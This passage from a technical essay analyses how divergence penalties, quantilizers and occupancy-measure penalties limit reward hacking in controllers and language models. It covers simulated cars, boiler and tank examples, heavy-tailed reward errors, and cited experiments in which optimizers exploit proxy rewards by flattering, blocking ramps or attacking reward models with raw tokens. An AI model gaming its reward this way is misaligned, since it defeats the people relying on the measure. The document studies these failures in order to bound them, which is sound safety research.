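Penalizing cars for departing from a policy based on half an hour of human driving cut their at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The share of these collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour also fell, from 23% to 2%. The penalized cars kept larger gaps, gave way at junctions and took about 6.4 seconds to complete a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the others. But they left the road about twice as often, so the share of scenes completed cleanly hardly changed.

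The 10-minute result is a reason for caution about poor references. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose because collisions not counted as the car's fault increased from 0.6% to 2.5% of scenes. A collision counts as the car's fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the car is moving toward it. Recorded vehicles can't brake, so they run into the car when it drives more slowly than the original driver did. On a real road, some of those drivers would have stopped in time, but others might not have if the car had slowed unexpectedly.

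Recorded traffic also favors human-like driving for a reason unrelated to anyone's expectations. The car under test replaces a human driver, and the vehicles around it had left room for that driver, so a car that follows roughly the same path at the same pace will fit into the gap. The penalty brought the car closer to that path, cutting its average error along the road from 13.3 to 5.6 meters.

A second test supports this concern. In 200 especially busy scenes, the 30-minute penalty cut at-fault collisions with recorded traffic from 4.9% to 2.6%. When the researchers replaced the recordings with simple simulated drivers that brake to keep a safe distance, the same penalty cut the rate less, from 3.8% to 2.8%. With the 3-hour penalty, the rate was 3.6%, almost the same as with no penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of traffic are stand-ins for people, and say they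 don't know how well the results carry over to real roads.

Their penalty is also the forward KL, the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so the surprise identity doesn't apply to it. When this penalty is small, the policy would forecast human drivers well, but human drivers might still forecast the car poorly. Jacob and colleagues used one direction in chess and Go and the other in Diplomacy. They didn't find the choice critical for their purposes, but they weren't trying to limit an observer's surprise.

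### Likeness, coordination and forecasts

Systems that behave more like humans are often also easier to predict and better at coordinating, but in the driving study, the model that resembled human drivers more closely overall handled traffic worse. A model trained purely to imitate 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 on a standard measure of realism, against 0.725 for the car with the 30-minute penalty, but it collided more than twice as often (4.4% against 2.0%).

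Forecastability needs its own definition. In robotics, *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) defines predictability as the probability an observer gives to a robot's motion when the goal is known. It defines legibility as the probability the observer gives to the right goal after seeing part of the motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with an arm that reaches for one of two neighboring objects. An observer who knows the target would expect a straight line, but that path doesn't reveal the target until late. A curve that swings wide at the start reveals the target early but is less predictable.

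Both papers assume that observers typically expect the most efficient path. If that were true everywhere, an optimizer with no penalty would be the most predictable, and penalizing it for departing from human behavior would make it less so. The assumption is reasonable for an arm reaching across a table but much less so for a boiler, because no operator can work out the best combined setting of 30 dampers by eye. For a boiler, past practice is probably a better guide than efficiency to what operators expect.

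*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested whether people could tell what a simulated robot had inferred about them. The robot guessed which goal a person was steering toward and helped them get there. Participants correctly named the robot's guess in 54 of 100 trials under the standard method. When the researchers designed the robot's motion to reveal the guess, participants named it in 96 or 99 of 100 trials, depending on the strength of the effect. This design improved predictability without using recorded human behavior.

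Ratings are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of predictability. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people drove alongside an automated car in a simulator and rated how much they agreed that they could anticipate its next move. These ratings measure the drivers' confidence, not whether they anticipated the car's moves correctly.

### What operators have and haven't tested

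No published study appears to have asked plant operators to predict the next action of a controller trained to stay close to their records. Swazinna and colleagues expect familiarity to build trust, but they tested LION without operators. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) supports its claim that a compressed-air controller is trustworthy by measuring which inputs drive the controller's decisions. An engineer can learn from this that the controller responds mainly to system pressure and forecast demand, but not whether an operator could predict its next action.

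In the nearest plant experiment, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*) put 47 people in a simulated control room for making formaldehyde, some with AI support that included suggestions from reinforcement learning and some without. The results suggest that the support reduced participants' perceived workload and improved their awareness of the situation. But the reward for the suggestions was based on keeping the process near its targets and included no penalty for departing from what operators do, so the experiment can't show what such a penalty adds.

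Westin, Borst and colleagues tested closeness to people's own habits more directly in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recorded how 34 air traffic controllers separated aircraft on converging paths. Weeks later, the same controllers received advice that matched their own past solutions, their group's usual solution, or an optimized solution that ignored their preferences. The type of advice affected how often they accepted it and how strongly they agreed with it. They responded better to the optimized advice if it kept the aircraft about as far apart as they preferred. In an earlier experiment that Westin and colleagues describe, 16 controllers unknowingly received replays of their own solutions as advice. They accepted these replays more often than advice that differed from their own practice, and responded to them faster.

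These results support the claim that familiar behavior is easier to accept. They also suggest that the choice of reference matters, since one controller's habits can differ from the group's. In another experiment that Westin and colleagues cite, models trained on one person's solutions did significantly better than models trained on a group's. But controllers judge advice after seeing it, so they can accept a solution without having predicted it.

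Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by pausing a plant simulator at intervals, asking operators to give probabilities for the controller's next valve setting, and scoring their forecasts by average surprise. Repeating the test with controllers trained under different values of β would show whether a smaller divergence from the records makes a controller easier to forecast.

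Such a test should also run long enough for the operators to learn how the controller behaves. As they watch it, they gradually base their expectations on what it does instead of on their own habits, so even a controller that never had a penalty surprises them less. Closeness to old practice would then matter most in the first weeks and, later, during upsets too rare for operators to learn how the controller responds to them.

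## How much harm a divergence limit still allows

Even if operators correctly predict a controller's actions nearly all the time, the controller can do great damage on the rare occasions when they are wrong. To judge a divergence limit, designers therefore need to know how likely a rare, harmful event can become under that limit.

### The price of a rare event

Let p be the probability of an event under the reference policy, and x its probability under the trained policy. The event can be a single action, such as closing an air damper completely, or any set of replies from a language model. Many policies give the event probability x. The one closest to the reference multiplies the probability of every outcome inside the event by x/p, and of every outcome outside it by (1 − x)/(1 − p), because uneven changes within either group would add divergence without changing x. The smallest possible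 divergence therefore has only two terms:

KL = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p))

A limit of K nats allows any x for which this is at most K.

Suppose boiler operators make one decision a minute and close the damper completely in one decision out of a million, or about once in two years. If the controller's divergence from the operators is limited to 1 nat per decision, it can still close the damper 9.5% of the time, or nearly six times an hour. With a limit of 10 nats, it can close it 76% of the time. It can close it every time if the limit is at least ln(1/p), or 13.8 nats, where p is the operators' one-in-a-million probability of closing it.

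The formula implies that x can't exceed (K + 0.7)/ln(1/p). This bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so making an event much rarer under the reference policy helps little. If operators closed the damper once in a trillion decisions, a limit of 10 nats would still allow the controller to close it in 39% of decisions. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a rare event of probability e^−M by the number M. M is also the number of nats needed to make the event certain.

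Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, write that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. By the formula, this holds only when the limit is small compared with ln(1/p). Even a limit of 0.1 nats lets the probability of a one-in-a-million event rise to 1.2%. But Cohen and colleagues are right that total variation distance, another common measure, does worse. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, so a limit of 0.1 allows any event to become ten percentage points likelier, including one the reference policy would never produce.

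These figures are what a limit permits. An optimizer will use the allowance for a harmful event only if the reward favors that event or something that causes it.

### Stricter limits on the same policy

To compare KL fairly with other measures, each limit should be just loose enough to allow the same useful policy. For example, a policy might sample only from the best 1 in 22,026 of the reference policy's outcomes, ranked by the proxy reward. Each outcome it produces is 22,026 times as likely as under the reference policy, so its KL divergence is ln 22,026, or 10 nats. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared probability ratio over the reference policy and subtracts one, which gives 22,025. A likelihood-ratio cap, which limits how many times likelier any outcome may become, must be at least 22,026 to allow this policy.

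For a single event, the chi-squared divergence is at least (x − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and the cap allows x to be at most 22,026p. The three limits then permit very different probabilities:

| Probability under the reference | KL of 10 nats | Chi-squared of 22,025 | Ratio cap of 22,026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

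If an event becomes a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the maximum probability allowed for it falls to a thousandth of its previous value under the ratio cap and to about a thirtieth under the chi-squared limit. Under the KL limit, it remains more than two-thirds of its previous value.

All three measures belong to the family of Rényi divergences, which has an adjustable "order". *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that order 1 is KL, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest ratio. Each limit in the table is therefore 10 nats at a different order. Raising the order never lowers the divergence, so the same number of nats is a stricter limit at a higher order.

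Mathematicians who study rare failures had reasons to prefer higher-order Rényi divergences before anyone applied them to language models. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) uses KL divergence to bound ordinary probabilities when a model may be wrong, and Rényi divergence for rare events. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) likewise recommends Rényi limits when the uncertainty concerns the tail of a distribution. Both papers deal with inaccurate models of a queue or an insurance portfolio, but the same calculation applies to an optimizer. It gives the highest probability a rare event can have under any distribution near a given one.

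Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference can also carry very different risks. Choosing the best of 60,000 replies sampled from the reference gives a divergence of about 10 nats. A reply that the reference gives once in a million times would be chosen at most 5.8% of the time, because that is its chance of appearing among the 60,000. Reinforcement learning with a 10-nat limit could give the same reply 76% of the time.

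### How budgets add up

Divergence adds up from step to step, so a limit that looks strict for one decision can be loose over a day. At 0.01 nats a minute, a controller can diverge by 14.4 nats in 24 hours, more than the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

If the 14.4 nats are a divergence budget for the whole day, the controller can behave exactly as the operators do for 1,439 minutes and close the damper completely in the remaining one, which can be the minute when the reward most overrates that action. A separate limit of 0.01 nats for each minute prevents the controller from closing the damper with certainty in a chosen minute, because it allows a one-in-a-million action only 0.16% of the time. Over the day's 1,440 minutes, the controller could still close the damper about 2.3 times on average, and at least once on 90% of days.

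A budget small enough to control rare events over a long period leaves little room for improvement. Suppose engineers allow 10 nats for a year. Spread evenly, that is about 0.00002 nats a minute. In the earlier example of a valve that operators set with a standard deviation of 2 points, the controller could move the average setting by only about a hundredth of a point. Saving coal requires a small, lasting change in every decision, which uses up divergence all year, whereas a single disastrous action uses it only once.

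Ratio caps also compound. If each decision can be at most twice as likely as under the reference policy, a particular series of 20 decisions can still be about a million times more likely.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a decision rule that caps the likelihood ratio. Jessica Taylor proposed it while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. The rule ranks the reference policy's actions by expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the reference's relative probabilities. Each of those actions becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. The policy that samples from the reference's best 1 in 22,026 outcomes is a quantilizer with q = 1/22,026.

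In the poem example, where the reference flatters 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 samples from the highest-scoring tenth of the reference's replies. That tenth contains all of the flattery and some of the gentle critiques, so the quantilizer flatters 10% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.25 nats. The best policy under a KL penalty with β at 1 diverges less but flatters 27% of the time. If the reward model scores flattery at 10 instead of 5, that policy flatters 98% of the time, while the quantilizer still flatters 10% of the time because its choice depends only on how the replies rank.

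Taylor's guarantee limits harm that the proxy reward leaves out, assuming that no action does negative harm. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the reference. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%. It holds even if designers don't know what the harm is. The quantilizer also earns the highest proxy reward possible under its cap on probability, because it gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows before moving down the ranking.

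But the guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of the risk the reference already carries. If operators cause a serious accident in one shift out of 10,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could cause one in every 100 shifts without breaking its bound. In Damani and colleagues' puzzle task, about a tenth of the demonstrations contained the cheat, so a quantilizer that sampled from the best tenth of such a reference could cheat every time. *When to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption that any failures people forget to include in the reward are not mistakes they often make themselves.

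A smaller q must also raise the proxy reward enough to justify the extra risk. Suppose the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference, with a standard deviation of s, and the average unlisted harm is k. The top 10% of actions average 1.76s above the mean and the top 1% average 2.67s. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% therefore gains 0.91s in proxy reward but raises the limit on harm from 10k to 100k. Judged by guaranteed results alone, this is worthwhile only if k is less than about a hundredth of s.

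*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee fails if actions can have large unlisted benefits as well as harms. Suppose operators' unrecorded precautions prevent about as much damage as their mistakes cause. These cancel out on average, so the reference looks harmless, but a quantilizer might keep the mistakes and drop the precautions. In that case, only exact imitation of the reference has a guarantee.

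Carey's analysis also implies that a plant controller that always chooses one exact valve setting exceeds every likelihood-ratio cap. Its KL divergence from operators' varied settings is also infinite. Engineers would have to allow some randomness in the controller's actions or define the cap over ranges of settings.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with recorded human play. In the first, the proxy reward was how far a one-legged hopping robot leaned forward, while the true reward combined distance traveled with time spent upright. A standard optimizer leaned forward and fell over. In the second, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the optimizer stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish. The third was a pinball game in which an optimizer could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward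 than the optimizers in all three tasks, but they did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. Only pinball met the conditions of the guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the best-scoring games, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

Long sequences of decisions remain a problem, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If each decision does separate harm, the harms add up, and a cap on each decision still gives a useful bound on the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to systems with a finite number of states, where the unknown harm is a penalty added at each step, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. A bound on summed harm doesn't cover harm that comes only from a particular pattern of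 decisions, each harmless by itself.

### When errors have heavy tails

The event bound limits how often a policy can exploit a mistake in the reward, but not how large the mistake is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when mistakes can be enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

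The result depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how the probability of a value above t shrinks as t grows. The tail is light if this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^−t, and heavy if it eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial returns have heavy tails, so a single extreme case can dominate the total.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a fixed c, by scaling the probabilities of all outcomes above t by the same factor. Each of these outcomes has a reward above t, so together they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/F(t)),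 where F(t) is the reference probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

Suppose c is 10. The table compares a heavy tail, for which F(t) is 1/t³, with an exponential one, for which it is e^−t:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
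|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less divergence by exploiting rarer and larger errors, but with the exponential tail this doesn't reduce the divergence needed. Chi-squared divergence reverses the incentive, because getting the same gain from rarer outcomes takes more divergence. It also limits the gain in any reward with finite variance to the square root of the divergence, measured in standard deviations under the reference. For a chi-squared limit of 22,025, the bound is 148 standard deviations, which is very loose.

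The penalized objective has no best policy in the heavy-tailed case. The formula for the tilted reference divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Z is infinite for any penalty coefficient β, so increasing β doesn't help.

If the true reward has a light tail, it can't keep rising with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that its possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The policy almost always behaves like the reference, very occasionally produces something with a huge, mistaken score, and ends up no more useful than the reference. It need not be much worse either, unless losses are also heavy-tailed. In that case, the same construction can give a policy an enormous expected loss with almost no divergence from the reference.

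The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed penalty coefficient, reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could still improve the true reward. They are more pessimistic about a cap or a fixed target for the divergence. A more extreme error is rarer under the reference, so producing it takes more nats of divergence. The policy can offset that increase by giving up improvements to its ordinary answers.

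For language models, the theorem carries over from distributions of rewards to policies because each new word is simply added to the text and the score depends only on the finished text. A plant controller can't choose among chance events in this way, so it can exploit a heavy tail only to the extent that its own actions bring about the extreme rewards.

### Light tails and dependent errors

When the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, optimization raises the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, it rises without bound as β approaches zero. If both are normal with equal variances, on average half of any high score comes from the true reward. For normally distributed rewards, the largest possible gain under a KL limit of K nats is √(2K) standard deviations, or about 4.5 for 10 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees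 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of the same square-root form for all rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The contrast doesn't depend on KL. Kwa and colleagues also considered selecting only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls back to its ordinary level if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, because an extreme proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang also trace the effect to the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

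A reward model's errors probably depend on the kind of answer it is scoring, so independence is a strong assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops it. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal and the true reward varies more, selecting for a high proxy still raises the true reward without limit. The paper also constructs a case where the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the true reward is smallest. In that case, selection drives the true reward to its minimum. In one version, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the true reward a hundredfold.

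Even with light tails, some forms of dependence between the error and the true reward limit how much selecting for higher scores can improve answers. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average, but for the rest it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Nearly all extremely high scores come from near-average answers with large errors, so selecting for higher scores can't raise the average true reward above 1.

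### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

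Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings with the highest possible Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of replies would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that the rewards are probably light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too. If the errors are light-tailed, the falling true scores that Gao and colleagues observed probably came from errors that depend on the true reward. However, Kwa and colleagues don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao's group used.

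A more aggressive search can find heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token codes directly, without the prompt and without requiring the codes to form readable text. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavy upper tail. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the extreme rewards were less pronounced and both scores rose and leveled off.

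The same pattern appeared with an ordinary reward made heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which preserves their ranking. But the coefficient was β = 1 for every order. Since a higher-order divergence is at least as large as KL, the Rényi penalties were also stronger, which may explain part of the improvement. In both experiments, the "true" score came from another reward model, not from people.

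The simplest remedy is to limit the reward for each outcome. If no reply can score above 10, exploiting a mistake in 0.001% of replies adds very little to the average. Kwa and colleagues note that the limit must apply to each outcome, not only to the overall average. Otherwise, an optimizer could nearly reach the maximum average with a few enormous scores and almost no divergence. Bounded rewards don't prevent ordinary reward hacking, such as the flattery in the poem example, which needed a score of only 5.

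Faulty plant sensors show why bounding the reward is useful. Suppose the reward is a boiler's efficiency, calculated as useful heat divided by measured fuel flow. If a failing meter gives readings scattered near zero, the calculated efficiency can be enormous, and its distribution has a heavy tail. A controller that could make such failures more frequent would need very little divergence to raise its average reward. Real efficiency can't exceed 100%, so engineers can reject or cap higher values without losing information. A fault that produced a plausible efficiency of 97% would still pass this check. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers cases like these, where a bad state falsely appears highly rewarding. It offers a partial remedy, a form of quantilizing in which the agent picks at random among states above a reward threshold. The agent will probably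 avoid the false ones if they are few.

Profit is harder to bound because its extreme values can be real. A power station may earn much of its annual profit during a few hours of very high electricity prices and lose several years' profit in one explosion. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent: if designers limited its reward to a fixed range, it would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. A power station's engineers could cap only the gains and count losses in full. The controller would then have less incentive to run during price spikes, but it could no longer earn an unlimited reward from a mistaken price or meter reading. Its reward would still not reflect any loss that the accounts leave out.

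## Small changes in action and large changes in outcome

The limits discussed so far compare what two policies do in the same situation, but actions also change the situation. A controller can choose almost the same valve setting as the operators every minute and still bring the plant to a state the operators rarely see.

### A tank that nobody corrects

Suppose a valve feeds a tank while a pump empties it at a steady rate. Operators aim for the valve opening at which inflow equals outflow, but their settings vary around it from minute to minute with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each extra percentage point of opening raises the level by 0.1% of the tank's capacity per minute. Nobody adjusts the valve in response to the level.

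A learned controller has the same scatter but opens the valve 0.2 points further on average, because its reward slightly favors a higher flow. Each decision diverges from the operators' policy by 0.2²/(2 × 2²), or 0.005 nats, by the formula for two bell curves of equal width.

Over a day of 1,440 minutes, the bias raises the level by 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,440, or 28.8 points. The scatter mostly cancels out and typically moves the level by only 0.1 × 2 × √1,440, or 7.6 points. The level would rise by 28.8 points or more on about one day in 14,000 with the operators in charge, but does so on half of all days with the controller. The effect of the bias grows in proportion to time, while that of the scatter grows only in proportion to the square root of time. For the first 100 minutes, the bias moves the level less than the scatter typically does, so someone watching the level would have trouble noticing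 the bias.

An operator can therefore foresee each action and still misjudge the result. If they forecast the valve settings from past practice, they have only 0.005 nats of extra surprise a minute, but they have 7.2 nats when they forecast tomorrow's level the same way.

That figure is also the total divergence of the day's actions, 1,440 times 0.005. The divergence in any result of those actions can't exceed this total. For the tank's final level it equals the total, because a constant bias shows up fully in the level. A divergence budget of 0.1 nats for the whole day would hold the average drift to 3.4 points. But a designer who looks only at the divergence per decision will see the same 0.005 nats whether or not the effects accumulate.

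### When operators' corrections help

Now suppose that operators do watch the level and close the valve a little when it is high. The controller copies this habit and adds its bias of 0.2 points on top. The level rises until the correction cancels the bias, and then it stops:

| Correction for each point of excess level | Average excess level in the long run | Normal wander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point of valve | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
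| 0.1 points | 2 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.01 points | 20 points | 4.5 points |
| None | No limit | No limit |

With the strongest correction, the controller's actions still diverge by 7.2 nats over the day, but the final level diverges by only 0.1 nats. The penalty also becomes a substantial obstacle to any large drift, because holding the level 28.8 points too high would require setting the valve 28.8 points above what operators would choose at that level, a divergence of 104 nats every minute.

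This protection is only as good as the operators' own corrections. With the weakest correction in the table, the level still rises by about 15 points on the first day. If engineers fit the reference policy to records that leave out the level, the reference contains no correction. Operators also can't correct what they don't see, such as slow wear inside a boiler tube, and a correction stops working once the valve is fully closed. In a reactor whose heat speeds up its own reaction, a small drift may pass the point where the usual correction is enough.

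### Comparing where policies go

An occupancy measure describes how often a policy visits each state, or takes each action in each state, over time. For a state s and an action a, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over all time steps. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for each pair, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward, whatever the reward is.

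Penalizing the difference between occupancy measures would detect the drift in the tank's level. The chi-squared divergence between the controller's and the operators' valve settings is 0.01 each minute, but the divergence between the tank levels they produce by the end of the day is about 1.8 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures to state when a proxy reward is safe to optimize. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a number above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They then prove that

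true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r

Both gains are relative to the reference policy and measured in standard deviations of that reward under that policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The policy must not visit any state-action pair that the reference never visits.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error, which has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. Chi-squared divergence limits how far the average of any quantity can rise (see the previous section), so the error can add at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy's average. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

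Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and χ² is 1. The error can then account for up to 0.6 standard deviations of proxy gain. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the bound is negative, and the true reward may have fallen.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a useful policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy would improve both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. The bound also depends on r, which designers can't measure directly if they can't measure the true reward. Designers who have a sound estimate of r can use the bound as a practical test, because a policy is better than the reference if the right-hand side is above zero.

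### Why action penalties have no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give this guarantee in general. The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other measure in a family called f-divergences, with any increasing function applied to the average. For each such penalty, they construct a system where some policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

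In the construction, the system nearly always starts in a good state, and one action moves it permanently to a bad one. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state, but it agrees with the true reward in other parts of the system, so the two still correlate. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.999, the reference policy takes the switching action once in 1,000 steps, and the new policy takes it twice. The KL divergence in the good state is only 0.0004 nats per step, but the good state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states falls from a half to a third. With a longer horizon and proportionally rarer switching, the divergence per step approaches zero while these shares stay the same.

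Laidlaw and colleagues fix the penalty first and then choose a horizon long enough to make it ineffective. But a designer who knows the horizon beforehand can multiply the penalty coefficient by its length, which turns the average into a total. For KL, that total limits the divergence between occupancy measures, but it doesn't give the guarantee above, which needs chi-squared divergence. The total is also stricter than necessary wherever the system corrects itself. In the tank with the strongest correction, it would be 7.2 nats for a change that hardly affects the level.

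Bounds based on the largest divergence in any one state are weaker still. *SAT* (2026), which trains teams of language models, limits the shift in occupancy to 2γ/(1 − γ) times √(δ/2), where δ is that largest divergence. With the tank's 0.005 nats and a γ of 0.999, the bound is about 100. Two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2 on this scale, so the bound doesn't restrict the shift at all.

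### Insulin, traffic, lockdowns and tomatoes

To compare the penalties, Laidlaw and colleagues used simulations in which reinforcement learning was known to exploit the proxy. In one, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes based on their glucose levels. The true reward measures the patients' health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In the traffic simulator described earlier, the proxy rewards average speed. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.

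The researchers ran each kind of penalty at several strengths, five times each. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength, in thousands for insulin and traffic. Higher is better:

| Training | Insulin | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
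| Proxy, chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on occupancy | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

The insulin example is much like the tank example. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are close to the reference's but tend to be slightly smaller. Its patients typically have glucose levels far outside the healthy range. At its best strength, the action penalty prevented this, but it also prevented any improvement on the reference. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. Most of this came from penalizing occupancy rather than from using chi-squared, since KL on occupancy did nearly as well.

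In traffic, by contrast, a KL penalty on actions achieved 70% of the possible gain. The unpenalized cars had learned to block highway on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the exploit probably requires actions that are unusual in themselves. An action penalty can discourage those.

The advantage of occupancy penalties varied. The figures in the table are for penalties on states and actions together. When the researchers used chi-squared to penalize the occupancy of states alone, the traffic result was −2.18, much worse than with the action penalties and barely better than the reference. In the pandemic simulator, the best occupancy penalty recovered only about a fifth of the possible gain. The comparison also uses the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust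 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that designers can't do this when the true reward is unknown.

### The cost of measuring occupancy

An action penalty takes little compute because the program already has the probabilities that both policies give to each action. Nobody can directly calculate how often a policy will visit each state of a complex system, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a second neural network trained to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. An optimal discriminator's output for each state-action pair is the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. The program subtracts an amount proportional to that ratio from the reward, improves the policy, and then trains the discriminator again on the policy's new behavior.

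The penalty depends on the accuracy of this estimate. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments, they found that policies still visited combinations of state and action that the reference never reached, where the penalty should in theory have been unlimited. The original discriminator had received too few updates to detect those combinations, and training it longer made such visits much rarer. In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the discriminator flagged no such visits, which could mean that there were none or that it failed to detect them. Liu and colleagues consider rare states an open problem. In their analysis, the discriminator's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

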